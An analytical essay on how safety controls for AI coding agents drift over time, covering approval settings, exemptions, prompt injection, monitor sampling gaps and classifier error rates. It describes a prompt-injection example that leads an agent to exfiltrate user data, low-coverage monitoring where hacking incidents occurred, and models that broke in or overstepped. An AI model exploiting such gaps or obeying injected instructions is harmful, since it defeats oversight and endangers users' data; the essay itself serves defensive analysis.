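The loosening of approval settings is the best evidence that controls drift. Anthropic describes the shift towards automatic approval as gradual, "suggesting a steady accumulation of trust". It adds that Claude Code asks for approval of every action by default, so some users may be changing a setting they never wanted. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* also mentions more ambitious tasks and a better product as reasons for the general trend towards autonomy.

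The growth of exemptions is similarly ambiguous. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a permission prompt, and Anthropic says the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. But a rule stays in place until somebody removes it. If 2% of the users without a rule wrote one each week, the share would rise by about a point a week, matching the reported growth, even if nobody's attitude changed. The share of permission prompts that users refused also fell from 7% to 3% between two of Anthropic's posts, but the agents may have been proposing fewer bad actions by then.

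It is also unclear what these users are drifting from. The F-15 pilots had written orders, while a developer working alone has only a default setting they are free to change. Rasmussen's model fits the developer's case better than Snook's, because it requires only a way to save effort and a risk that is hard to see.

Anthropic's training environments show two smaller signs of drift. Reviewers sometimes dismissed valid flags as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in use. This resembles how NASA's reviewers came to accept eroded O-rings, though Anthropic doesn't say whether dismissals became more common over time. The company also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which it tries to avoid because this could teach a model to hide its thinking. It traced the fault to several misconfigurations, and found other problems that came from "messy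 code accumulating over time".

This sorting probably understates drift, because AI controls are young. The greasing interval grew over three decades, whereas Anthropic's filters were less than a year old when the company closed the gap. The label "latent condition" also fits almost any weakness that nobody noticed, and it doesn't predict which limits will fail.

A gap can also start as a defect and last because of something like drift. Nine months without a warning from the contractors' platforms may have made Anthropic's "very low" rating in February easier to accept, even though the flag that turned off logging made warnings impossible.

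### Rehberger on trust in agents

In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's theory to AI in an essay called *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. His main argument, quoted by Willison (2025), is that companies treat the output of language models as reliable, although it is unpredictable and an attacker can sometimes control it, and let it trigger actions with serious consequences. Because nothing usually goes wrong, they become less careful or skip human oversight on the grounds that "it worked last time", mistaking the absence of a successful attack for good security.

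Rehberger is especially concerned about *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions to an agent in content it reads, such as a web page or file. If an attack would succeed one time in 20 but nobody has tried one, the agent could complete 10,000 tasks without incident and its owner would have learned nothing about its resistance to attack. Shuttle flights were better evidence, because every launch at least tested the O-rings.

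The comparison with Vaughan is looser because NASA formally accepted each departure from the original design. To show the same process in AI, Rehberger would need an example of a company that once treated model output as untrusted, then noticed signs of danger and officially accepted them. Many agents may have had too much access from the start. Replit's agent could change live data because of how the product worked, and nothing in the public accounts suggests that the company gradually relaxed a stricter rule.

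Some of the added trust may also be justified. In July 2026, the evaluation company Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each for a study that Anthropic commissioned. No attacks succeeded against three Claude models with automated review switched on. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% succeeded with its own automated reviewer and 19.03% with full access. Ten attempts at the same scenario are not independent tests, so no successes across 72 scenarios is still compatible with a success rate of about 4% on similar ones. The attacks had also been optimised against an older Claude model. Still, a company that relies on tests like these has a better reason for its trust than one that relies only on the system having worked before.

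Willison (2026) agrees that automated review is better than constantly clicking to approve actions, but wants more independent confirmation that it stops prompt injection. In one example, a malicious software package tells the agent to run an ordinary-looking command before testing the code, and the command sends out the user's data. Willison doubts any automated reviewer could catch this, and prefers to keep data and dangerous tools out of the agent's reach.

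Willison had predicted a "challenger disaster" for the security of coding agents in 2026, involving prompt injection. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models that year were serious, but they don't confirm the prediction because the models acted without hidden instructions from an attacker.

Rehberger's argument explains loosened approval fairly well, but it explains the missing biological filters poorly. Anthropic had overlooked its contractors' platforms in its February risk report; it had not come to trust the contractors through months of good experience.

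### Growth without a relaxed rule

A gap can widen even if nobody changes a rule, a setting or a habit. Suppose an organisation's agents take a million actions a month, and 1% of those actions go through a channel that its limits don't cover. Activity on that channel grows by 30% a month, and all other activity grows by 5%. After *n* months, the uncovered share is:

0.01 × 1.30ⁿ ÷ (0.01 × 1.30ⁿ + 0.99 × 1.05ⁿ)

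| Month | Uncovered actions | Covered actions | Uncovered share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1% |
| 6 | 48,000 | 1.33 million | 3.5% |
| 12 | 233,000 | 1.78 million | 11.6% |
| 18 | 1.12 million | 2.38 million | 32% |
| 24 | 5.43 million | 3.19 million | 63% |

Few channels grow by 30% a month for two years, but a new one can easily do so for several months because it starts from almost nothing. After a year, someone reading only the enforcement log would see 80% more checked actions than at the start and no sign of a problem. If covered and uncovered activity both grew by 30% a month, the uncovered share would stay at 1%, but the number of uncovered actions would still rise 23-fold in a year.

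Fixed review capacity has a similar effect. According to rud.is, Anthropic's monitoring of internal use passes about 50 agent records a week to people for review. If agent activity doubled and the reviewers still read 50, the share they read would halve. The monitoring is also uneven, covering 25% of the consequential tool calls from common coding agents but only 0.2% of other internal traffic that involves tools. The blogger says the hacking incidents behind Anthropic's raised risk rating all happened in the traffic sampled at 0.2%.

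In April 2026, Anthropic concluded that its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. An organisation can watch for this problem by comparing each channel's growth with growth in the activity its controls check, instead of waiting for somebody to break a rule.

### Measures for each route, and their costs

A harness could refuse to start when its settings contain a limit that no enforcement code handles. The team would also need a test that attempts the forbidden action. Adding these checks takes some engineering time, and programs with old or badly chosen limits will stop working. The test has to run wherever the software does. Bhardwaj and colleagues found three test files that loaded on their own operating system but would have crashed on any other before running any tests.

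An organisation can stop new channels from escaping its limits by blocking them by default. A new platform would then have no access to a model until somebody had connected the filters and logging. This would have helped with a platform like the contractors' even if nobody had listed it as a risk, because the engineers setting it up would have found that the platform didn't work. Anthropic now blocks outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default.

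Blocking new channels by default delays every launch, including harmless ones, but adding missing controls later can be very disruptive. During its security effort in 2026, Anthropic paused most new features and surfaces, and it separately froze changes to its training environments for about a month. A company that blocked new channels from the start would probably face less disruption in total, even counting the delay to each launch.

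Exemptions should expire. An expiry date would have forced somebody to look again at the old instructions that let Anthropic's helper agents skip permission checks. It might also have made AISI reconsider open internet access as models improved. Expiry dates do add paperwork, and sometimes an exemption will lapse in the middle of urgent work. A company with 200 exemptions that last 90 days each would have to review about 811 renewals a year, or three every working day. Staff could easily start approving these as automatically as they approve an agent's commands, so the software should cancel any exemption that nobody has used since the last renewal.

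Claude Code's automated review mode ignores exemptions broad enough to let an agent run almost any code, rather than deleting them from the settings file. This avoids breaking anyone's set-up, but the exemptions apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode.

When people have become lax about following a control, the best remedy is to ask them for fewer approvals and let a sandbox or classifier handle the rest. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because somebody has to configure each new capability and anything that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. A classifier needs less maintenance but makes mistakes.

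Guarding against rewritten rules requires different measures, since the people who change the rules usually have the authority to do so. A company could publish the old wording beside the new, explain what evidence justified the change, and refuse to loosen a rule while a pending release depends on the change. thezvi expects AI companies to adjust a threshold whenever a model technically crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and wants them to honour such thresholds even when this seems pointless. A company that does so will sometimes delay a safe product because of a badly written rule.

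There is a good case for allowing some changes because, as Thezvi points out, a company that can never loosen its rules can't risk writing strict ones. A waiting period is probably a reasonable compromise, since it lets a company correct a mistake but makes it harder to change a rule to suit an imminent launch.

### Blocked work and workarounds

The main objection to stricter enforcement is that it stops useful work and encourages people to get around it. For approval prompts, the objection is largely right. Vorwerck (2026) writes in *Running auto mode in production* that reviewing every command becomes a bottleneck once agents run for hours or in parallel. Anthropic reports that the software company Gusto adopted automated review because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers to bypass the checks entirely.

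Anthropic's classifier shows how large the trade-off between wrong blocks and missed cases can be. The fast first check, used alone, wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the real cases in which Claude had overstepped. Adding the slower second check cut the wrong blocks to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. A developer whose agent takes 200 ordinary actions a day would see about one wrong block a day instead of 17. Anthropic chose the more permissive two-check version, which was probably sensible because many developers would turn off a control that wrongly blocked their agent 17 times a day.

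The objection is much weaker against limits on what an agent can access. Anthropic notes that a company can use an agent with read-only access to a database far more widely than one that can change live data. The read-only agent can do less, but its owner can let it run unsupervised for longer and give it to more people. A company that refuses to enforce such a limit may have to supervise the agent closely or not use it at all.

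How a control stops an action also affects how much work is wasted. A mistaken block by Claude Code's classifier usually leads to one retry, but spending and time limits can waste more. Bhardwaj and colleagues' harness keeps a reserve for a final turn. Without it, each run would start over with the same budget, and a task that needs more than one budget would never finish. The harness also records whether a run hit its declared limit or the operator's separate timeout, so that nobody mistakes an exhausted budget for a fault.

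Some people will still need to do what a control forbids, and giving them an official way is better than letting them invent one. Claude Code has a category of actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, that its classifier should never approve. A user who needs to take such an action must leave the automated mode or run the command personally. A company can record when this happens and reconsider a limit that people often have to bypass.
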